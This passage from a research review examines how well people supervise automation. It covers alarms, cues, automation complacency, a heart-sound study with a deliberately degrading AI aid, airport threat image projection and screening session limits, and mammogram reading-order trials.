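Johnson favours event triggers for emergencies because they put a person in control when critical decisions arise. An employer might go further and give the supervisor more work whenever the risk is high, such as when the test car approaches a school. The experiments described here provide only indirect evidence for this policy, because none of them gave people more work in response to increased danger. Parasuraman and his colleagues returned a task at a set time or after poor monitoring, Di Flumeri and colleagues returned work after low vigilance scores, and Mishler and Chen spread their questions at random.

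Periodic manual control may work partly because supervisors on a quiet watch have attention to spare, which they may not have in a high-risk period such as crossing a busy junction. In the 1996 experiment, the main benefit came after the manual period, when the automation was running again. That suggests returning the steering to the driver on a quiet street and resuming automation before the car reaches the school. The system would need enough information about the route to plan this, and a sudden danger would leave no time for it.

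The potential gain from concentrating manual practice in risky periods depends on how strongly failures cluster. Suppose 60% of failures occur in the riskiest fifth of the time, and manual practice can raise detection from 35% to 62% for a fifth of the time. Spreading the benefit evenly would raise overall detection to about 40%, while concentrating it in the risky periods would raise it to about 51%. But if the extra demands of a risky period cut the 62% to below about 40%, an even spread would work better. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same amount of manual work and varying whether it came before the risky periods, during them or at random.

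## Experiments on alarms and automated second checks

Adaptive automation encourages supervisors to watch the process, but an alarm can discourage them from watching because they expect it to sound if anything goes wrong. Experiments show how much alarms and automated second checks add to people's own effort and how much they replace it.

### Cues that reduce the decrement

In 2003, Hitchcock and colleagues published an experiment in which people watched a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes and reported planes on a collision course. As Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman explain in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (2009), the display changed 30 times a minute and showed each picture for 0.3 seconds. Three groups heard a recorded voice say "look" to signal that a collision course was due within the next five pictures, or about ten seconds. The cues were right every time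 for one group, 80% of the time for another and 40% for the third, and participants knew these figures. A fourth group received no cues.

All four groups did about equally well at first. Detection then held steady in the group with fully reliable cues and fell in the others. By the end, it was highest with fully reliable cues, followed by 80% reliable cues, 40% reliable cues and no cues. Blood flow in the right half of the brain, which the researchers treat as a sign of how much attention people have available, followed the same order, but only when the planes were faint.

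The researchers reasoned that people with perfect cues could save their attention for the few seconds after each one. If so, the cues helped by making most of the watching unnecessary. That is harmless while every target event triggers a cue, but people who look only when cued will miss any event that comes without one. Joel Warm, one of the researchers, also warned in the University of Cincinnati's *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* (2003) that cues must be highly reliable, or they may bring little benefit and take up the observer's attention.

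### How people adjust to reliable machines

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested how well people catch failures that occur without a cue. In two experiments, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. The more reliable the system was, the more they trusted it and the worse they monitored it. At realistic levels of reliability, they monitored very poorly. They also did worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays were harder to check.

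The researchers also recorded whether participants noticed a single failure in three sessions. That rate is much closer to real supervision than the 12 failures an hour in the experiments on returning work. In another flight simulation with a single failure, more people caught it if it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten.

Checking a reliable machine less often is partly sensible, because there is less to find. The number of target events that the person and the machine both miss is therefore a better test than how often the person checks. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey had 65 engineering students steer, manage fuel and watch four engine gauges in a flight simulation. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each of three ten-minute blocks. Four groups had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed some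 malfunctions, and a fifth had no alarm.

The last column below is a calculation from their results. It assumes that students dealt with every malfunction the alarm announced.

| Malfunctions the alarm caught | Share of its misses that students caught | Malfunctions that both missed |
|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 75% | 7.9% |
| 75% | 71% | 7.4% |
| 87.5% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 93.75% | 51% | 3.0% |

Students with the best alarm caught the smallest share of the malfunctions it missed, but student and alarm together still missed the fewest. If these students had been as watchful as those with the worst alarm, the joint miss rate would have been about 1.6% instead of 3.0%. The alarm therefore replaced some of their effort, but its benefit outweighed the loss. However, the differences in the middle column were not statistically significant, and the 51% figure is based on only 39 misses across 13 students.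 By the last block, the four groups with alarms no longer differed significantly in how many malfunctions student and alarm caught together.

Students with the more reliable alarms caught fewer of the alarms' misses, but overconfidence does not explain this, because they underestimated the alarms' reliability. They guessed 80% when it was 87.5% and 87% when it was 93.75%. Eye tracking showed that these students spent a small, steady share of their time looking at the gauges. Students with the least reliable alarm came to look at the gauges about as much as those with no alarm. Their steering had started as the best of any group, but it got worse while the others' improved.

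Wickens and Dixon pooled 22 studies and concluded that automation less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. Onnasch and colleagues later found a milder effect. Even their worst alarm improved detection, but students had to take attention from other tasks to make up for its misses.

Over a longer watch, people may also start to ignore good advice. In a two-hour simulation, 131 students in Florida supervised four drones. Software marked the tanks it classed as hostile in a photograph and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student then had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. The software was correct about 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

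Both groups agreed with the software less as the session went on. Given its accuracy, they agreed too often at first and too seldom by the end. In the group with poor software, accuracy was below its initial level from about 45 to 105 minutes. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. An easier task, counting green diamonds, produced no clear trend in agreement.

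The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by agreeing more. They suggested that judging the software's advice felt like an extra task, which students dropped as they tired. The difference from Bailey and Scerbo's results may also come from how often people saw the automation fail. The students had to respond to every recommendation, and even the better software was wrong about one time in eight, which reminded them of its faults much more often than a rare failure would.

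### False alarms and tired operators

Supervisors have to keep watching the system if its alarm misses events, and they have to keep checking whether alerts are real if it often sounds falsely. People who hear alarms constantly start to respond late or not at all, a problem called alarm fatigue. According to *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, intensive care staff may face more than 1,000 alarms a shift, which works out to about one every 43 seconds over 12 hours.

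*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes several experiments on how people react to false alarms. In a drone simulation by Dixon and Wickens, participants responded to alerts more slowly and less accurately when many of them were false. Madhavan and colleagues found that people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even if it was perfect on hard ones. In a simulated luggage search, however, people found more threats when the false cues pointed to objects that didn't look like threats. Obvious false alarms are easy to reject, but they also make people doubt later warnings.

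Smith and colleagues then tested cues on people who were short of sleep. They analysed results from 36 active-duty military personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. Each person stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four searches. In three of these, software circled possible targets, and the person accepted or rejected each circle. The search without circles took place in the morning or early evening, when participants were still alert.

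| Search | Cues | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | No | 78.7% |
| Alert | Yes | 79.4% |
| After midnight | Yes | 80.5% |
| Next morning | Yes | 78.3% |

The cues did not measurably help alert participants, who raised about as many false alarms with them as without. This may be partly because these participants rejected 22% of the correct cues and accepted 27% of the false ones. For security reasons, the researchers do not disclose how many targets the software marked, so readers cannot calculate how much a more trusting operator would have gained. Each search also contained only five targets of the main type, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

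Detection remained good overnight, but nobody searched without the cues when tired, so this is not evidence that the cues protected people from fatigue. The tired sessions also came last, so practice may have hidden a decline.

By the next morning, participants did get worse at one skill, judging how likely they were to be right, mainly because they had become more confident in their false alarms. In real missions, commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected threat.

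### An AI aid that gradually fails

Alarms in experiments usually have a fixed error rate, but real software can deteriorate after months of good service. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied whether physicians would notice such a decline. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system offered an answer for each recording, and participants learned beforehand that it had been 96% accurate in validation.

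The researchers had scripted the AI's answers to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only 12.5% of them mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

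Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half first gave their own judgement and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could revise. Researchers call this second procedure cognitive forcing, and it is meant to stop people from just adopting the machine's answer. It did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who judged first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

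Among people who judged first, the accuracy of initial judgements did not fall significantly over the four blocks. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so it could disagree with them only when they were right. They therefore lost accuracy by changing correct answers to incorrect ones. Their confidence in their initial judgements also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which suggests that they blamed themselves for the growing disagreement.

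The experiment is a severe test in some respects. A real malfunction would seldom make every answer wrong, and half the recordings were abnormal, far more than a screening programme would find. Participants could not examine a patient or ask for another test. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue might explain part of the decline in final accuracy, although the stable first judgements make this less likely. But physicians on a busy ward would have less time to notice a fault, and a gradual fault would be harder to spot.

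Small losses of reliability are easy to miss. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability fell by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. They were more likely to report a failure after a larger loss and after more trials. After a small loss, they were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90% reliability than at 75%.

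Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%.

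In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, while the AI worked well, participants were right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, participants were right 58% of the time. If these were the only two states, the human check would improve average accuracy only if the AI failed completely in more than about 13% of cases. The check would be worthwhile at a lower failure rate if it mainly prevented the more harmful errors. Still, a hospital that expects failures to be rare needs a check that lowers accuracy less while the AI is working well.

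### Inspecting after a robot

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether this happens when the partner is a robot. They analysed results from 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. The students used a mouse to move a small clear window over each blurred picture, which let the researchers measure how much of each board they inspected.

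Half the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had apparently marked the defects, and they had to correct its mistakes. Students saw the robot moving over the boards and could hear it as they worked, but it did not inspect anything. Its marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter it missed 5 of the 24 defects.

Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of these five defects on average, while those working alone found 4.2. The two groups uncovered about the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it and reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues suspect that students in the robot group kept moving the window as before but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, an employer could not detect the loss of attention by timing inspections or tracking where people look.

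The evidence for this is modest. The difference was less than one defect per person, and the reported significance seems to come from a one-sided test. The result would not reach the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The students also expected the robot to mark defects, so an unmarked board gave them reason to think it had none. Either loafing or a reasonable change of criterion would produce the same result.

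The robot still helped. Together, a student and the robot caught about 22.3 of the 24 defects in the last block, assuming that students left the correct marks in place. A student working alone found about 19 in a typical block. If the students with a robot had searched as well as those working alone, each pair would have caught 23.2 defects and missed about half as many as they did.

Feedback on individual performance may prevent this loss. In Cymek's earlier experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring of automation checked it less than people who monitored it alone, and the team did no better than one person. When people sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the team did better. An employer could produce similar feedback for someone who works with a machine by planting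 defects that the machine leaves unmarked, although the robot experiment did not test this.

### Making the second check independent

Two checkers are likely to miss the same problems when they use the same data, such as one noisy heart recording. Separate sensors help, but the software that processes their readings can undo the benefit. In 2008, a fault in the software that filtered sensor readings on an Airbus A330 caused an accident near Learmonth, Australia. Backup systems that used the same filtered readings would have been affected by the same error.

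The second checker's effort can also depend on whether they see the first checker's findings. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, compared the two arrangements in pairs of people who inspected images for rare targets, one after the other. The second person showed no sign of loafing when they could not see the first person's marks. When they could, they spent significantly less time searching, but found about as many targets as the first person and raised fewer false alarms. Teams found more targets than individuals under both arrangements.

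Hiding the first findings therefore helps maintain the person's effort but makes false alarms harder to reject. An employer could avoid this trade-off by revealing the machine's marks only after the person has searched. The heart-sound experiment shows the risk of letting that person then change the answer, so the employer could keep the person's original judgement on record and send any disagreement to someone else.

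A hospital could also use recorded first judgements to detect that the machine has deteriorated, even if no individual physician notices. Suppose physicians classify 80% of heart sounds correctly without help, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 90% accurate, they would disagree with it in 26% of cases. If its accuracy fell to 60%, disagreement would rise to 44%, and at 0% it would reach 80%. Ten cases from one physician would be too few to detect the rise from 26% to 44% reliably, but a hospital could pool hundreds. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect such faults. This use would justify some of the extra time that first judgements take, and making them might also help physicians keep their diagnostic skills.

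Lowering an alarm's threshold gives supervisors more false alarms to check but fewer target events to find without a prompt, which is the task people do worst. This favours a low threshold, as long as supervisors have time to check the alarms properly.

For example, the alarm described earlier, which catches 90% of target events and sounds for 5% of harmless cases, would produce about 50 false alarms in 1,000 cases. If 1,000 cases arrived every hour and each false alarm took two minutes to check, one supervisor would need 100 minutes to check an hour's false alarms. Raising the threshold until only 1% of harmless cases set off the alarm would reduce this to 20 minutes, but the alarm would then catch only about 73% of target events.

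A graded warning, which indicates how strong the evidence is, could ease this trade-off. None of the cues, alarms or AI answers in these experiments indicated this strength, so the possible benefit has to be estimated from theory. If 1 in 1,000 cases is a target event, an ideal supervisor with a d' of 2.5 who uses the same yes-or-no alarm at its original threshold catches about 33% of target events. A supervisor who saw the sensor's full reading instead, and combined it perfectly with their own evidence, would catch about 55%, with roughly the same number of false alarms. Real supervisors would gain less if they gave the reading the wrong weight, as the physicians did when they abandoned correct diagnoses because an AI gave a different one.

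## Airport baggage screening: injected threats and the 20-minute limit

For about two decades, airports have planted artificial threats in X-ray images and limited how long screeners look at the images. Their records cover far more cases than the experiments described so far, and the screeners are trained staff doing their normal jobs. But almost no passenger carries a bomb, so airports have very few real threats to check either method against.

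### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection (TIP) software merges X-ray pictures of prohibited items into the X-ray images of passengers' bags as they go through the machine. It picks each picture from a library and puts it at a random position in the bag's image. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. One European airport had two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, showing every item from four angles. At least 600 in each library were of bombs, and the rest were mostly of guns and knives.

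The screener has a limited time to clear each bag or report a prohibited item, for example 12 seconds at one airport and 20 at another. After reporting a TIP image, the screener sees a message that the threat was artificial and inspects the bag again without it. A message also appears after a miss. If the screener reports a bag that has no TIP image, a message confirms that none was shown, and staff check the bag further, for example by searching it by hand. The system records each hit and miss, and airports often calculate a screener's hit rate every six months.

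*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a different version for checked baggage. Screeners of checked baggage often work out of sight of the passengers, so the software can show them a complete image of a bag that is not on the belt. Some of these images show harmless bags, which lets the airport measure false alarms.

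Screeners at a cabin checkpoint can see the real bag, so threat image projection (TIP) software can only add an item to the bag's X-ray image. When screeners report a bag with no added item, it may contain a real knife or a bottle of water. The system does not separate these correct reports from false alarms, so the airport cannot calculate a false-alarm rate.

### What the rules require

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which sets out the EU's detailed aviation security rules, people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes without a break. They may then do other work, but should not review images again for at least 10 minutes. The limit for cabin baggage applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners of checked baggage and cargo also have a 20-minute limit.

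In February 2026 the Commission adopted amendments it described as minor. The reasons in the European Commission's draft (2025) mention neither screening time nor TIP.

Many countries require TIP, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must have extra training and pass a test before they resume screening.

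US screeners have worked at the X-ray for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour between sessions. Much of the US research on how their performance changes over time is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge the basis for this schedule.

### How many images a reliable score needs

Airports use TIP to measure screeners' performance, to motivate them and to help them find real threats. Researchers have mostly studied how well it measures performance. A score is reliable if a screener would get a similar one with a different set of TIP images. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some TIP images are much harder than others, so a score based on only a few depends heavily on luck.

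Hofer and Schwaninger tested the reliability of screeners' hit rates by comparing odd and even days. For 333 cabin screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 with seven months of data. For 74 screeners of checked baggage, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16. The cabin screeners caught nearly all the TIP images, so good and mediocre screeners had similar hit rates. The images of checked baggage were harder, and each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag, so luck mattered less.

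A much larger analysis by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, gives a better idea of how many images cabin screeners need. It covers 1.2 million TIP images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. Reliability rose with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

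where r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new test is. The table gives the number of images needed per screener.

| Reliability | Suitable use | First half-year | Last half-year | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about one person | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | Preferable for decisions about one person | 357 | 728 | 481 |

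The average screener saw 345 TIP images in six months, enough for a score with a reliability of 0.8. But the number varied widely between screeners, and in the last half-year 82% of those in the analysis saw too few to reach that level. An airport that used such scores to decide who needed retraining would sometimes pick the wrong people.

As the average hit rate rose to around 90% or higher, screeners' scores became harder to tell apart, so each screener had to see more TIP images for the scores to be distinguished. Buser and colleagues could not determine whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned the images. A screener who worked all four years and saw the average number of TIP images would have seen each item roughly four or five times. Replacing the easiest images would help distinguish screeners' scores and keep screeners from relying on memory.

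Even a perfectly reliable hit rate depends on a screener's criterion, or how readily they report a bag, as well as on how well they can tell threats from harmless objects. Individual cabin screeners studied by Hofer and Schwaninger reported between 0% and 19% of bags that contained no TIP image. Suppose two screeners are equally good at recognising threats, each with a d' of 2.5, but one reports 2% of harmless bags and the other 10%. Their hit rates would be about 67% and 89%, so the airport might send the first for retraining and praise the second.

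### How realistic the images are

Screeners sometimes recognise a TIP image because it looks wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine screeners about this, then had 51 others rate 600 TIP images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 24% of the images contained a visible flaw (an "artefact") and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario. About a third had at least one of these problems.

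The most common artefacts came from the item's position. A bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings. In the unrealistic scenarios, the threat was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

Artefacts could undermine TIP because screeners might get good scores by spotting them, and might start to look for them instead of weapons. To measure the effect, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners who had not taken part in the earlier study each inspect the same 600 images. A quarter of the images contained threats.

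Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that passed through other objects were not. An odd angle can attract attention before the screener recognises the object, but a screener has to find both a bomb and a shoe before noticing that one goes through the other.

The estimated effect was small. An odd angle reduced misses by about 6.5 percentage points, but only about one image in six had one. Without this flaw, the airport's overall miss rate for TIP images would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The angle of the threat itself and the objects covering it mattered much more.

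The estimate depends on the researchers' statistical model, because they used existing TIP images rather than adding artefacts to a random selection. The participants also knew they were taking a test, and threats were far more common than at work. Still, screeners at the airport caught 88% of TIP images, which they could not have done by relying on artefacts found in a sixth of them.

A more serious problem is that the software often puts threats in bags that are easy to search. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Using simple bags less often would also reduce artefacts, which affected 24% of all TIP images but only 6% of those with at least moderately complex contents.

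An artefact that does not help a screener find a threat may still matter, because it can reveal that the threat is artificial. In the laboratory, Wilkinson's artificial signals worked best when they were identical to real ones and came with feedback. TIP provides feedback, but many of its images are not identical to those of real threats.

### Covert tests with real objects

In a covert test, someone tries to take a real prohibited object through the checkpoint without the screeners knowing it is a test. Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 such tests at the same airport. All the objects were in baggage, and most were bombs. The screeners found 79% of the objects.

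Screeners with better TIP scores also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the object, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another. The larger analysis is therefore the best evidence that TIP scores partly reflect the ability to find real objects.

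Screeners caught a larger share of TIP images than of real objects, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats. The gap may come partly from the easy TIP images, but it also depends on how difficult the covert tests are. According to the researchers' model, a screener at one checkpoint with an average TIP score would find a gun in about 82% of the simplest tests but only 35% of the most complex. An airport can therefore raise or lower its covert-test results just by changing where it hides the objects.

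The quality-control team reviewed each test's difficulty after learning the result. If it tended to rate missed objects as harder, the true difference between simple and complex tests would be smaller than the model's estimate.

Covert tests can reveal failures that TIP cannot, because they also cover hand searches and pat-downs. A screener who reports a bag and then reads that it contains no TIP image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Frequent covert tests with real objects may help by giving screeners a reason to keep treating such bags as suspicious.

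### Whether TIP motivates screeners or improves detection

It is plausible that TIP motivates screeners by giving them feedback, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research showing that feedback improves motivation and performance at work, but that research concerns jobs in general and does not compare screeners with and without TIP.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores. This gives screeners a reason to catch TIP images, but also to report more bags, which lengthens the queues.

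The case that TIP helps people find real threats comes mainly from the laboratory experiments on prevalence. But even with TIP, threats appear in only 1% to 4% of bags, a lower rate than in most of those experiments. Screeners also stop many bags for ordinary items such as bottles of liquid, so they may expect to find something in a bag but not expect a bomb.

In Becker's experiments, people became better at finding the kind of target the experimenters had planted, but not other kinds. This supports filling the library mainly with bombs, the rarest and most dangerous items. It also suggests that TIP would help less with a weapon that looks unlike anything in the library.

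### Why baggage screening differs from Mackworth's clock

The EU introduced its 20-minute limit more than two decades ago, probably on the basis of vigilance research. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, attributes this explanation to an airport security expert and reports finding little research on baggage that could have justified the limit.

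Baggage screeners have two advantages over the people who watched Mackworth's clock. First, an X-ray image stays visible long enough for a briefly distracted screener to look again. The clock's signal, a skipped step, was over in a moment, and no signal in See's meta-analysis lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, so people who looked away could miss one entirely. Second, a screener has to make a decision about every bag, while a clock watcher who had stopped paying attention could do nothing.

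Checkpoint screeners also have small interruptions, such as sending bags for searches, asking colleagues for advice and waiting for passengers to clear the end of the belt. Inspectors in other jobs often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes before they have to attend to something else.

These differences might delay a decline without preventing it. The US results available to researchers are mixed. Some show performance getting worse over time, some show it improving and some show no change. To find out when a decline begins, the US Transportation Security Administration planned a test in which about 240 screeners from six airports would inspect images for two hours without a break. Researchers would measure performance for each five-minute interval.

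Some airports now send X-ray images to a quiet room away from the checkpoint. These airports have a reason to want longer sessions, because screeners lose time walking there and back at each rotation. Baggage screening is otherwise well suited to short watches, because the next screener needs almost no briefing.

### Sixty minutes in the laboratory

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested the limit with 71 professional screeners from a European airport. Each inspected simulated cabin baggage for 60 minutes on two days, three to five weeks apart. Half the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb on one day, and one in eight did on the other. Some screeners took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, as the EU rule requires, and the others worked without breaks.

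The hit rate did not change significantly over the hour, and breaks made no significant difference to it. Between the first 20 minutes and the second, the false-alarm rate fell when threats were less common and rose when they were more common. It then stayed about the same. Screeners had evidently adjusted their criterion to the number of threats they were seeing.

The researchers had told them the prevalence beforehand, but the adjustment still took time. This is encouraging for TIP. Screeners know that nearly every bomb they see is artificial, but if their criterion depends on how often they see one, the artificial bombs could still make them readier to report a real one.

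The researchers also found that d' is a poor measure for this task. It was higher when threats were less common, although screeners were also working faster. It is hard to believe that they had become both faster and better at recognising threats. The standard calculation assumes that evidence from threats varies as much as evidence from harmless bags, but some threats are obvious and others are almost invisible. The researchers therefore used

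dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

where s is the standard deviation for harmless bags divided by that for threats. The usual d' assumes that s is 1, but they estimated it at 0.65. By this measure, sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes and did not fall later.

The lower value of s also reduces how much TIP can achieve. Suppose a screener finds half of all threats and then relaxes the criterion by one standard deviation of the evidence from harmless bags. The hit rate would rise to 84% if s were 1, but only to 74% with s at 0.65, and false alarms would increase by the same amount in either case.

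The experiment does not rule out a small decline in hits when threats are rare. When one bag in eight contained a threat, each screener's hit rate for each 20 minutes was based on only about a dozen threats. Hit rates also changed differently over time in the two prevalence conditions, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Even with TIP, threats at a real checkpoint are far rarer than one bag in eight.

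Screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress afterwards. The researchers could not tell from a single hour whether repeated long sessions would harm screeners' health or performance, so they moved their research to an airport.

### Longer sessions at a working airport

For four months, Buser and colleagues let one group of screeners work for up to 60 minutes at a time in a remote room, while a control group kept to about 20 minutes. They randomly assigned about 50 screeners to the groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Screeners in the first group could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. The researchers measured performance with TIP, and staff rescreened every bag that had contained a TIP image.

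| Measure | Sessions of up to 60 minutes | Sessions of about 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 min | 20.8 min |
| TIP images found | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 s | 3.8 s |

None of the differences in performance was statistically significant. But individual hit rates varied so much that the true effect of longer sessions could have been a loss or gain of about four percentage points. A loss of four points would matter to an airport, so the study supports further trials but does not prove that longer sessions are harmless.

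During longer sessions, the hit rate fell significantly only when screeners inspected many images per minute. The researchers' model implies that at this pace a typical screener would find about 87% of TIP images relatively early in a session and 81% relatively late. At an average pace, the figures are 87% and 85%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Meuter and Lacherez had found a similar pattern in TIP records from an Australian airport, where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute. Buser gives two different figures for this drop. One is about 2 percentage points, and the other is a fall from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The second would be a much stronger argument for keeping sessions short at busy checkpoints.

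As sessions went on, the screeners in Buser's field study also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. She suggests that they were reporting less to save effort, as a theory by Rubinstein predicts, rather than losing the ability to recognise threats. The field data cannot confirm this, because the system did not record whether a searched bag contained a real prohibited item.

Results from late in the sessions are hard to interpret because tired screeners could leave, so those still working after 50 minutes may have been unusually alert that day. When screeners gave a reason for stopping early, the cause was usually external, but in 129 cases they had decided to stop themselves. A fixed 60-minute session would keep people at the screen who would otherwise have left.

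Screeners who worked longer sessions did not report more distress or worry, and they felt more engaged. This may be because they liked the quiet room or the freedom to choose when to stop, or because they were more aware of taking part in research. Fifteen of them answered a later survey. They put the ideal session at about 32 minutes on average and said continuing became difficult after about 39. The study did not measure eye strain.

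Buser concludes that regulators could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, preferably with some choice for the screener. The evidence supports trying this in remote rooms when the flow of bags is moderate. It does not support the same change at noisy, busy checkpoints, where it might be better to base session length on the number of images inspected. Differences between individual screeners explained far more of the variation in hit rates than session length, pace, date and time of day combined, so better selection and training may help more than changing the schedule.

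### The shortage of real threats

Airports can use their records to track performance over months, identify screeners who need help and check whether a new schedule affects the detection of TIP images. These records cannot show how many real bombs or guns screeners miss, because a missed threat usually leaves no trace. A year without an attack may mean that screening worked, that it deterred attackers or that nobody tried.

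Covert tests are the closest substitute, but they are scarce. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had about 1,000 TIP images for every covert test in the analysis, and each screener who was tested had only two or three tests in four years. If a longer session reduced the detection of real objects from 79% to 75%, the airport would need about 1,700 covert tests under each schedule to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. At the rate in the analysis, this would take nearly 12 years.

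## Medicine: randomised trials and large deployments

Medicine can test some of the four methods against real outcomes, sometimes in randomised trials, because missed cancers tend to come to light and cancer is common enough to count. A missed bomb usually leaves no trace, but when a specialist passes a mammogram as normal and the woman later develops symptoms, a biopsy can confirm the disease and a registry can link the diagnosis to the mammogram. Breast screening in England finds cancer in about one woman in 115.

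### Reading mammograms in opposite orders

In the English screening programme, two specialists separately examine every batch of mammograms. If both read in the same order and both tire, their lapses will fall on the same women near the end. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple way to prevent this overlap. One reader went through the batch forwards and the other backwards, so that each would be fresh when the other was tired.

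The trial ran for a year at each of 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each of about 37,700 batches to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and recalled 4.14% and 4.17% respectively for further tests. If reading in opposite orders had made the two readers' lapses fall on different women, the readers should have disagreed more often, but they disagreed on 3.43% of women with opposite orders and 3.48% with the same order.

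The researchers designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the confidence interval excludes a gain of more than about one per 2,500. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as planned, which would have diluted any benefit. In most centres the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres whose software hid it.

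The most likely explanation is that readers had no lapses in attention to separate. Individual readers were as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth woman as in the first. Over the same 40 women, the share they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. This pattern would arise if readers became stricter about whom to recall, but had started out so lax that nearly all the women they stopped recalling were healthy.

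A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial could not show what happens in longer sessions.

### Up to 200 mammograms without a break

Many readers go straight from one batch to the next. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's records to follow readers through sessions of up to 200 women, which take most readers more than two hours. The researchers counted a session as over when a reader entered no decision for 20 minutes. They also added 2,046 cancers that were found through symptoms within three years of screening.

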